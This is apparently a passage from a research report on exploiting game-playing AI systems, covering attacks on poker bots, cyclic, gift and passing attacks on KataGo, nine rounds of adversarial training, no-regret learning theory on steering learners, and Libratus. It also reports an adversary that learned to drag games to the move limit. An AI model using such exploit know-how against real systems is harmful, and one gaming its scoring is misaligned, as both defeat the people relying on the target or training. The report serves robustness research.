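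Lisý and Bowling ran the method against four bots built for an annual computer poker competition. Every bot lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to the best version of the attack, even after allowing for chance. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that begin each hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. In the 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three bots in their matches against each other. The researchers played 100,000 hands in each test, but only to measure the result accurately.

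The method depends on some knowledge of poker. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, it won only 0.76 big blinds per hand from the bot Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet, it won 3.76, because it no longer bet heavily before it had learned much about the target's cards. Timbers and colleagues later trained their adversary against a reconstruction of Slumbot, without any poker-specific rule about waiting, and it won 1.26. The two targets may not have been identical, but the comparison suggests that one piece of expert knowledge helped more than all of the adversary's practice.

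Local best response can also miss a weakness. Most of the bots save memory by treating similar hands as the same, and the method does well against the errors this causes. Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished every hand but planned for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. When local best response was limited to the same four actions, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response would have won 0.09. With 56 bet sizes, it won 2.4, because the bot had no good way of dealing with bets it had not planned for.

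### Poker from observed hands

Poker players usually have a record of earlier hands, but not the target's strategy or a copy of the target to practise on. They also do not see an opponent's cards when the opponent folds. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, studied how an attacker can use such a record in limit Texas hold'em, a version with fixed bet sizes and at most three actions at each decision. They warned that a small record may mislead the attacker and that the opponent may have changed strategy since the hands were played.

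To measure how often an opponent folds in one type of situation to within five percentage points, an attacker needs to see that situation about 400 times. If it comes up once in a hundred hands, that takes 40,000 hands, whereas local best response gets the same information from a single look-up. Limit hold'em also has far too many decision points to measure one by one, so the attacker must group them into a manageable number of types and hope that the opponent plays similarly within each.

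An attacker who has seen few of an opponent's games can limit possible losses by exploiting less. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the safe strategy half the time and plays paper the other half wins an eighth of a point per round from the rock-heavy player. That is half of what always playing paper wins, but the most the player can lose also halves, to half a point per round. Johanson et al. (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, looked for good compromises between exploitation and safety in poker by solving a modified version of the game. Their strategies exploited a suspected habit while limiting the loss if the opponent did not have it, and were much more robust than plain best responses.

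Johanson and Bowling's later method also solves a modified game. They report that it performs well even with very limited data, but acknowledge that it only partly meets the two goals of exploiting the opponent and staying safe. Ganzfried's *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) still described the effectiveness of learning to exploit opponents in games with hidden information as "quite limited".

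### The attacks compared

The table sets these attacks against the four conditions from the beginning of the report.

| Attack | Frozen target | Access to responses | Practice without penalty | Legal moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Network output for any position | 91,800 games | At most 362 | Won 99.9% against KataGo without search |
| Cyclic adversary, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Network output for any position | 1.01 million games | At most 362 | Won 97.3% against KataGo with 4,096 visits |
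| AlphaZero attack, Timbers and colleagues | Yes | Network output for any position | 100,000 learning steps | At most 362 | Won 90% without search, 65% with 800 visits |
| Local best response, Lisý and Bowling | Yes | Strategy for all 1,326 hands | None needed | Up to thousands | Won over 3.18 big blinds per hand from each competition bot |
| Strategies from observed hands, Johanson and Bowling | Assumed, but possibly wrong | Observed play only | Limited record of past hands | At most 3 | Partial exploitation, with limited risk |

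The three Go attacks had all four conditions. Lisý and Bowling's attack had no practice games and faced a very large set of legal moves, but it still won heavily because its access was so complete. Johanson and Bowling's method had no query access, and its attacker had to give up some possible winnings for safety, even though limit hold'em has the fewest legal moves of any game in the table.

Access and practice therefore seem to be partial substitutes. An attacker who knows the whole strategy can calculate a response, one who can query the target needs many games, and one who can only watch gets a weaker result. But the attacks involve different games and targets, so they do not show how much each condition matters on its own. All the clear successes in the table were against frozen targets, so these attacks give no evidence about a target that learns.

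Timbers and colleagues suggest that if adversaries cannot realistically probe a program, its developers may reasonably give more weight to its ordinary results against other players than to its worst-case performance.

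## Does an exploit survive retraining of the target?

The cyclic adversary trained against a frozen KataGo network, but KataGo's developers kept releasing stronger ones. In mid-December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on examples of the cyclic attack, a method known as adversarial training. Other researchers then attacked the patched networks, and Wu patched KataGo again.

### The first patch

Wu picked positions from the adversary's games in which the attack was partly complete. He also spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from one of these positions. Wang and colleagues quote his comment from that day, "we'll see if that tiny rate has any effect".

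The adversary won far fewer games after KataGo was retrained. It had won all 50 games against the last network before retraining, with KataGo at 200 visits. Against a network of the same design released in May 2023, it won 5.9% of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search, none of 50 games at 32 visits, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

The patch used far less compute than the adversary, which had taken 2,223 V100-days to train. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) estimates that KataGo's training between those two networks took about 2,800 V100-days. If games from the special positions took 0.08% of that, they used a little over two V100-days. Wu later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of loop, but even 0.3% would be less than ten V100-days.

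### The adversary recovers

Wang and colleagues then continued training the same adversary against patched networks, a process known as fine-tuning. They started with an early patched network at 32 visits and worked up to the May 2023 network at 2,048 visits.

After another 1,154.9 V100-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games (17.5%), too few games for a precise estimate. It still captured a loop, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of a corner. Its win rate against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

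After retraining, KataGo defeated the particular adversary Wu had trained it against, but the underlying weakness remained, and a modified adversary could exploit it.

The second attack needed much more compute for what it achieved. The original adversary, trained from random weights, had won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits after roughly 1,200 V100-days. Wang and colleagues estimated by eye from the training curve that the fine-tuned version might need about 10,000 V100-days to pass 90% against the patched network. They thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo too compute-intensive to exploit. However, their estimate came from a run that crashed twice and that they cut short to meet a conference deadline, and later attacks needed less compute.

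### Later KataGo networks

Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network.

The team first fine-tuned the recovered adversary against KataGo, switching to newer networks as the developers released them over several months. After another 1,098 V100-days of training, it won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The stones inside its loop formed nearly the same shape every time. The team suspects that adversarial training had left fewer ways to attack KataGo, so the adversary had to specialise.

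A different adversary found a weakness unrelated to loops. The team trained it from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to use loops, hoping it would explore more widely. It won 91% of games against the target network playing at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the team estimates that the target overtakes the best humans.

The team calls this the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but the adversary arranges the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The exchange brings a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, and the gift would gain nothing if those moves were legal. In a sample game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo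 estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, without harm, and lost the game through gifts at moves 344 and 366.

The gift attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits, and the attack won no games against several other networks the team tried. The adversary also needed supervision during training. At one point it had learned to drag out most games until they hit the move limit, and the researchers had to change the scoring to stop this.

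In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. This patch also worked, and faster than the first one. When the team tested both adversaries against a network from May 2024, the loop adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

The team then fine-tuned the recovered adversary from 2023 again, directly against the May 2024 network. It learned to build larger, longer loops, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This took 293 V100-days, about a quarter of what the first recovery had taken, and the win rate was still rising when the team stopped. The earlier guess of 10,000 V100-days now looks far too high. The new adversary also did better than the previous one against the December network, so the team thinks the previous adversary progressed slowly because of its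 long curriculum and narrow strategy, not because that network was harder to beat.

Human players could use the new attacks too. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversaries' games and then played the December 2023 network without computer help. He beat it at 4,096 visits with a large loop on his third attempt. With the narrower loop, he needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he succeeded only after disguising his final threat as an ordinary attempt to cut off other stones. He could use the gift attack only when KataGo played without search.

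KataGo's developers started releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024. The attack team did not target these because it would have had to adapt its software, and apparently nobody has published a new attack on them since.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu patched KataGo against attacks that other people had already found. Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks by training KataGo and an adversary in turn. They started with the unpatched KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then froze it and fine-tuned the adversary against it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary's share was more than 200 times as large as in Wu's first patch.

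After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against. At 256 visits, it usually won more than 95% of games against the latest one, but rarely 100%. It remained vulnerable at very low visit counts.

The team then trained the adversary against this final network for another 1,005 V100-days. The adversary won 59% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512.

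Every adversary in the series captured a loop, but the stones inside the loop changed from round to round. They formed a very large group in one round, a small group on the edge of the adversary's own territory in others, and a diamond of four stones in the last. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can defend the same way each time by capturing the stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. KataGo, however, seems to have learned separate defences for different shapes.

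A real attacker probably couldn't practise against the intermediate networks from each round, so the team also trained an adversary against only the final one, starting again from the early version that didn't use loops. It still learned to build loops. With less than 5% of the compute used to train the target, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, fine-tuned from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

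The last of these adversaries begins the game by passing several times. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, switching off a default setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply defeats this adversary. The researchers suspect that if they had trained the adversary with the setting off, they would have found another one.

The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits the original network won 66% of games against the final one, though both are far stronger than any human.

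### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

Wu's explanation for the loop weakness depends on information moving through a convolutional network in short steps. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. If the short steps cause the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch by self-play, using 563 V100-days. They estimated that it was about as strong as the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After 409 V100-days of fine-tuning, a new version of the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat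 the transformer at that level with a loop, and found this the easiest of his attacks.

In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the loop cut that estimate to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly.

This is good evidence that convolution alone doesn't cause the weakness. Too little training doesn't explain it well either, since the transformer became vulnerable early in training and did not become less so as it improved. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

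Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes such a network, which cut the original cyclic adversary's average probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the paper reports tests only against an adversary that already existed and leaves other adversaries to future work. KataGo's patched networks also did well against old adversaries, so the result is weak evidence of how the combined network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

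### What the attacks cost

The table lists the new attacks on defended networks. "Added training" is the compute used to train each adversary from an earlier one. The last column also includes the compute used to train that earlier adversary.

| Target | New attack | Win rate (target's visits) | Added training, V100-days | Total as share of target's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Loop at the side | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) | 1,155 | 13% |
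| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 1,697 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow loop | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large loop | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 293 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary in the series | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 1,005 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary that saw only the final network | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 1,237 | 5% |
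| KataGo after nine rounds | Passing at the start | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 211 | 9% |
| Transformer | Loop | 78% (65,536) | 409 | 467% |

The compute shares for KataGo are lower than in the previous section because Tseng and colleagues account for the deeper searches in its later training. They estimate that the original adversary used 10% as much compute as KataGo, rather than 14%.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. Every defence fell to a new attack, which usually took a fraction of the compute that had gone into the target. But the target's compute includes all of KataGo's Go training, most of which had nothing to do with defence. The transformer has the highest figure in the last column largely because the team trained it so briefly. For the final adversary, the team got 26% by counting the compute for the earlier adversaries as part of the target's training.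 Without it, the figure would be about 33%.

Attacking took about 18 times as much compute as patching. Over the nine rounds, the team used 5,114 V100-days to train adversaries and 282 to train KataGo to beat them. The exact ratio depends on when the researchers stopped each run, and they think they could have avoided 420 V100-days of attack training in the fourth round. Even so, training the adversary took more compute than training KataGo in every round.

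The 18-to-1 ratio overstates the defender's advantage, because KataGo could learn to beat an attack with little compute only after someone had found it, and finding it took most of the compute. Wu got his examples from researchers who had done the search and gave him their games. If an attacker kept an adversary secret, the defender would have to search for the weakness alone. Over the nine rounds, the defence therefore used 282 V100-days plus the compute for the eight adversaries KataGo trained against after the original, and the last attack still beat it.

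That makes the variety of attacks the defender can find more important than the effort each patch takes. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate attacks, so that a program can train against many more. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, they also propose finding training methods that let a program generalise from a few attacks to the whole type. The results so far suggest that this is the harder problem, since KataGo didn't learn to handle loops in general even after nine rounds of training against them.

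### Does more search make up the difference?

The defences made attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 10 million visits, while no adversary in the table won more than 56% against a patched KataGo at 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's shorter account of the work, also reports that new attacks took more training compute than attacks on the undefended KataGo.

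Part of the reason is that practice games against a target that searches deeply take a lot of compute. For the adversary that saw only the final network, reaching a given win rate at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute as at 256. The team therefore trained these adversaries mainly at low visits and hoped that the result would carry over to higher ones.

Some exploits survived retraining and others didn't, and the researchers could not predict which would. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred V100-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An adversary that stalls at 4% might be about to do the same or might never improve. The final adversary in the series beat the network from the nine rounds at high visits, where the two adversaries trained with less compute had failed.

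A defended program should also be able to correct its mistakes by searching longer. To check this, the team measured how quickly each defended network improved with more search visits against a fixed adversary and against a fixed copy of itself. The networks needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than their own copies. Extra search helped much more against the gift attack and the attacks on the final network that took less compute.

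### Frozen again before each attack

Although KataGo changed between attacks, every adversary in the table trained against networks that did not adapt to it. Even when the team switched to newer KataGo releases, each release stayed fixed during the games and had not been trained on games against the new adversary. In the nine rounds, the two sides took turns, and the adversary had between 238 and 1,195 V100-days to train against a fixed KataGo before KataGo was retrained in response.

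Training in turns matters because KataGo adapted much faster than the adversary. In the first round, KataGo's win rate against the adversary levelled off after 14 V100-days, and the adversary then needed 238 to find its next strategy. If KataGo had been learning at the same time, it might have fixed each weakness while the adversary was still learning to exploit it, or it might have kept losing to one kind of loop after another.

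Tseng and colleagues suggest online defences, which would update the target while an adversary is still looking for an exploit, and stateful defences, which would remember earlier queries and react to suspicious ones. They tested neither, and apparently nobody has tested either in Go since.

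## What remains of an exploit when the target learns during play?

No KataGo network learned while an adversary practised against it, but game theorists have studied, in general terms, targets that learn from each round. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can still win more than a fair share against such a target, but only up to a limit, and the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

### Regret and the Hedge rule

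Regret is the difference between what a player earned over a series of rounds and what it would have earned by always playing the best single option. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the rock-heavy player loses a quarter of a point per round, while scissors would have won a whole point. Its regret therefore grows by 1.25 points per round and reaches 125 after 100 rounds.

A no-regret learner is a player whose regret per round approaches zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Its total regret can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

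A target that learns by always using whichever option has done best so far is predictable. Suppose it has two options, and for each one the attacker has a move that beats it and loses to the other. The attacker can beat whichever option is ahead, so the target loses every round, although either option used throughout against the same moves would have lost only about half the rounds.

The Hedge rule, also called multiplicative weights, avoids this by choosing at random, with better odds for options that have done well. *Adaptive Hedge* (2011) defines the probability of choosing option $i$ as proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the total that option $i$ would have lost so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.74, an option that has lost one point more than another is about half as likely to be chosen.

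If the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, a short argument limits Hedge's regret. Give each of $N$ options a starting weight of $1/N$, and after each round multiply its weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$. If the best option loses $L^*$ in total, its final weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}/N$, so the weights of all the options add up to at least that. But when the learner's expected loss in a round is $h$, the total weight after the round is at most $e^{-\eta h+\eta^2/8}$ times what it was before. Putting the two facts together over $T$ rounds gives

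$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad options, and a high one makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives the best compromise as $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which keeps regret to at most $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$. The learner must know the number of rounds in advance to choose that rate. A learner who doesn't know it can guess, and double the guess each time play outlasts it, but the limit on regret is then somewhat weaker.

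### Why the attacker's gain is limited

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that in a zero-sum game, an attacker's total gain over the fair value is at most the learner's regret.

To see why, treat the proportions of the attacker's moves over $T$ rounds as a mixed strategy. By the definition of the game's value $V$, some reply holds this strategy to an average of at most $V$ per round. If the learner had used that reply in every round, the attacker would have won at most $VT$. The learner did not know the reply in advance, but this added at most its regret $R$ to the attacker's winnings, so the attacker won at most $VT + R$.

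For example, suppose an attacker at rock-paper-scissors played paper 50 times, rock 30 times and scissors 20 times. Always playing scissors would have won 50 rounds and lost 30, putting the learner 20 points ahead. If its regret was 15, the learner still finished five points ahead.

The limit holds even if the attacker knows the learner's rule and adjusts to everything the learner does. The attacker can also try to mislead the learner, but in a zero-sum game it loses more than it gains by doing so. For example, it could play scissors for 100 rounds to make rock look good, losing nearly 100 points. It could then switch to paper and win for about 50 rounds, until scissors caught up with rock in the learner's totals.

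### An example with a thousand options

Suppose the target chooses among 1,000 complete strategies and loses 1 point per lost game and nothing per win. The fair value is half a point per game. The table compares the upper limit on the attacker's gain against Hedge with the gain against a frozen target that loses every game.

| Games | Limit on total gain against Hedge | Limit per game | Total gain against the frozen target |
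|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 0.59 | 5 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.19 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 186 | 0.019 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 0.0019 | 500,000 |

Over ten games, the limit is higher than the most that anyone could win, so it doesn't protect the target. It starts to matter at the 14th game. After that, the attacker's total gain over the learner can still rise, but the limit doubles only when the number of games quadruples. The number of options matters much less. Going from a thousand options to a million raises the limit over 100 games from 19 to 26.

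The attacker would need to keep changing its play to get close to these figures. Suppose its exploit always beats 999 of the options and always loses to the last one, the cure. If the attacker repeats the exploit for 100 games, Hedge is more likely than not to choose the cure by the 11th game and almost certain to by the 16th. The attacker wins about 10 games, compared with 50 in an even contest.

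The limit is close to the best possible for this rule. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that an opponent who can set every option's loss in every round can force the same amount of regret on Hedge. Varying the learning rate during play can't reduce this by more than a third. In a particular game, the attacker can cause only the losses that its moves allow, so its gain may be well below the limit.

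### What the limit assumes

The first assumption is that at least one of the target's strategies counters the exploit. If the exploit beats all 1,000, the target loses every game but has no regret, because no other strategy on its list would have done better. The fair value in the theorem is the value of a game in which the target can use only those strategies, which may be much worse for it than the value of Go.

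Listing every possible strategy would not solve this in practice. A complete strategy for Go specifies a move in every position, and the logarithm of the number of such strategies is larger than $10^{170}$, so the limit would be meaningless for any match that could ever take place. A learner therefore needs a short list that includes good strategies. KataGo's developers had no such list when they dealt with the loop attack, and had to train a new network.

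Hedge also requires the payoff that each option would have earned. In rock-paper-scissors, this is easy to work out for all three options once the opponent's throw is visible. In Go, the target sees how the attacker responded to the moves the target played, but not how the attacker would have responded to others. In poker, the target often does not see the attacker's cards even after losing a hand.

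Deng and colleagues note that no-regret rules also exist for learners who see only the result of the option they chose. But these learners learn much more slowly. In the example with one cure among 1,000 options, a learner who had to try them one by one would lose about 500 games on average before finding the cure, compared with about 10 for Hedge.

Finally, the limit applies to a total over many rounds, in which no single loss can count for more than one point. It doesn't protect a target that one defeat would remove for good before it could learn from the loss, as might be true of an entrenched AI. With 1,000 options and a single round, the formula allows a gain of 1.9 points, though only one point is at stake.

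### Steering a learner

The zero-sum bound depends on any misleading play lowering the attacker's own payoff. When the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed, the attacker may be able to mislead the target without that loss.

Deng and colleagues give a small game in which an attacker uses this to steer a learner. Each cell below shows the attacker's points first and the learner's second, with one of the paper's values set to 0.1 for simplicity.

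| | Learner picks Left | Learner picks Middle | Learner picks Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker picks Top | 0, +0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attacker picks Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

The attacker gains points only when it picks Bottom and the learner picks Right. Suppose first that the attacker has to announce a fixed mix of Top and Bottom, and the learner gives its best reply. The most the attacker can earn this way, called the Stackelberg value of the game, is 0 here. If the attacker picks Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the attacker loses 2 points. If the attacker picks Bottom exactly half the time, Right becomes a best reply, but the attacker's gains and losses cancel out.

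An attacker that changes its play over time can do much better. It picks Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner nearly always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far, as Hedge does when one option is well ahead.

| Rounds played | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Learner's next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
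| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

From round 551 onwards, Middle would have earned the learner a point every round, but the learner avoids it until the end because of its bad record in the first half. The learner picks Right for about 450 rounds, and the attacker earns about 900 points. In the original version, the bonus of 0.1 shrinks as the game gets longer, and the attacker's average approaches 1 point per round.

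The learner ends with a total of 0. No single option would have earned it more, so it has no regret, and it also earns 0 when the attacker commits to the best fixed mix. In a game like this, the attacker can gain without the learner losing, although a quicker switch to Middle would have earned the learner about 450 more points.

Deng and colleagues show that a stricter standard of learning, called no swap regret, prevents this. A learner meets it if replacing one choice with another, in every round where it made that choice, would not have gained it much. The learner above fails, because replacing Right with Middle wherever it picked Right would have gained it 450 points. Against a learner that meets the standard, the attacker's average cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. The same limit holds under the weaker standard if the learner has only two options or the game is zero-sum.

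However, an attacker can get the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating one well-chosen mix, provided that none of the learner's options is redundant. The attacker adjusts the mix slightly so that the reply it wants is clearly the learner's best. If any other reply earns the learner at least 0.1 less per round, and its regret over a million rounds is at most 1,858, as in the earlier table, it can give the wrong reply in no more than about 18,600 rounds, or 2%.

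In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the fair value, so getting it gains the attacker nothing. In other games, it can be well above what the attacker would get at equilibrium. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found that when both players learn with no swap regret, at least one of them would do much better to stop learning and commit to its best fixed mix in almost every game with no equilibrium in unrandomised choices. Zero-sum games are the main exception.

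Auctions are a more practical case. Deng and colleagues describe earlier work on a seller facing a buyer that learns to bid. If the buyer uses a rule such as Hedge, the seller can design the auctions to earn more per round than the best single auction would.

Steering also becomes harder when there are several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn a point whenever they coordinate, which they can do in two ways. One way also gives the attacker a point, and the other gives it nothing. If the learners start with the second, neither has any regret, so neither has a reason to change. The attacker earns 0, although the Stackelberg value is 1. D'Andrea proves that a weaker guarantee holds if the learners meet a version of the swap-regret standard.

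### Finding out how to steer

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the learner's payoffs. An attacker who knows only its own has to discover the learner's from play, and whether it can do so depends on how the learner learns.

In the method Brown and colleagues propose, the attacker repeats one mix until it dominates the learner's experience, observes which reply the learner settles on, and then tests another mix. After enough tests, the attacker knows roughly where the best reply changes and can calculate a mix to commit to. The method requires each reply to be best for a reasonably large range of mixes, because the attacker may never find a small range.

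The number of rounds an attacker needs depends on how quickly the learner forgets. Some learning rules keep regret low over every stretch of rounds, so they respond quickly when the attacker changes its play. Against these, the number of rounds needed grows only moderately with the number of tests. Against a learner that weighs its whole history equally, each test has to outweigh everything before it. If the history must double each time, 20 tests take about a million rounds and 40 take about a trillion.

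Brown and colleagues prove that this slowness is sometimes unavoidable. In the games they construct, the attacker can find the best commitment reasonably quickly against any learner with no swap regret. Against one learner of Hedge's general type, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of options the attacker has. Learners with no swap regret are harder to exploit for more than the Stackelberg value, but in these games the attacker can find its best commitment against them much faster.

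*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that an attacker who knows only that the target is a no-regret learner cannot be sure of getting close to the Stackelberg value. The proof uses two games with the same payoffs for the attacker but different payoffs for the learner. Whatever method the attacker uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The learner can give misleading replies for a while because a no-regret rule allows it some losses.

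This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' method, which works against a broad class of learners if the attacker has enough time. The results probably differ because Brown and colleagues assume learners that keep regret low at every point during the game. Zhang and colleagues require low regret only over the whole game, so however long the attacker tests, some learner can mislead it for longer.

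An attacker who knows the learner's update rule can do much better. Zhang and colleagues study a family of rules that includes Hedge. They assume the attacker knows the learning rate and sees the learner's probabilities, not just its choices. Suppose a Hedge learner with a learning rate of 0.5 shifts its probabilities for two options from 50:50 to 60:40 after one round. The odds have grown by a factor of 1.5, so the first option must have earned $\ln 1.5 / 0.5$, or about 0.81 points, more than the second. By trying each of its own moves in turn, the attacker can recover all these differences, even if the learner adds random noise. The differences don't reveal the absolute payoffs, but they are enough to predict the learner's best replies.

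Seeing the learner's probabilities is close to the gray-box access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. Knowing how a learning target would act still helps an attacker, but the attacker must also know how the target learns.

### Libratus against four professionals

The poker program Libratus changed while skilled opponents searched for its weaknesses. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built it to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in that game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The players shared $200,000, most of it divided according to their results.

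Before the match, Libratus learned by playing a simplified version of the game against itself, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. At each decision, it kept a running total of its regret for not having chosen each option, and it chose options with higher regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, average play approaches equilibrium as both sides' regret per round falls to zero, so this gave Libratus a good general strategy, which they call the blueprint.

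The simplified game included only some bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101, the program could treat it as $100. Rounding across larger gaps was dangerous, as Lisý and Bowling's attack on other bots had shown. Brown and Sandholm measured the problem in a small version of poker with one bet size missing from the program's plan. Rounding to a nearby size left the program exploitable by 1.465 big blinds per hand. Calculating a new strategy for the rest of the hand, with the opponent's exact bet included, cut this to 0.119.

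Libratus did these calculations during play from the third betting round, and sometimes earlier. In most situations in the first two rounds, too much of the hand remained for a fresh calculation to improve on the blueprint, so Libratus still rounded bets there. Each night, it looked at the first-round bet sizes the four professionals had used most that day and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It chose three to work on, because the researchers expected the available computers to handle about that many in 24 hours. If the calculation for a bet size had settled by morning, Libratus added it to the blueprint.

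The choice depended on how often a bet size was used, not on whether it had won money. Frequency was a reasonable guide, since professionals who found a profitable size would tend to use it often. But in principle they could have exploited this by making many harmless bets of odd sizes to occupy the nightly repairs, or by saving their best discovery for the largest pots.

The repairs were designed to work against any opponent. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* contrasts this with the usual approach of modelling opponents and exploiting their mistakes, which can let opponents exploit the program in return. Libratus also varied its bet sizes at random by up to 8% between hands, so the professionals kept facing slightly different bets.

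The professionals compared notes every day. Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players* reports that halfway through, Chou said that "every time we find a weakness, it learns from us", and that the weakness would be gone the next day. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the professionals also began betting more aggressively early in the hand. Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus recalculated its play, but the nightly repairs applied to the early rounds.

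Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, and beat each of its four opponents individually. Brown and Sandholm report a statistical significance of 99.98%.

It is much less clear how much the repairs contributed. Libratus was $693,531 ahead after about 56,700 hands, roughly $12 per hand, and won about $17 per hand after that. This fits with improvement, but given the luck implied by Brown and Sandholm's significance figure, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The professionals were also changing their play. Tests against an earlier champion program show that the calculations during play made Libratus much stronger, but those tests did not involve the overnight repairs.

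The professionals also played too few hands to measure rare habits quickly. Together, the four of them played about 6,000 a day, so the 40,000 hands needed to measure one fairly rare folding habit would have taken nearly a week. By then Libratus could have repaired up to 18 bet sizes. An attacker practising against a frozen copy could have found a weakness in private and kept it for the match, but the professionals had to search for weaknesses in the same hands that Libratus used to choose its repairs.

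## Can an exploit be found with little or no access to the target?

The professionals who faced Libratus had no copy of it to practise against in private. An attacker without a copy can practise on a different system and hope the exploit carries over, or query the real target and risk detection. Researchers have studied the first approach mostly with Go programs and the second mostly with image classifiers.

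### Opponents the adversary had never met

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other strong Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It had won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

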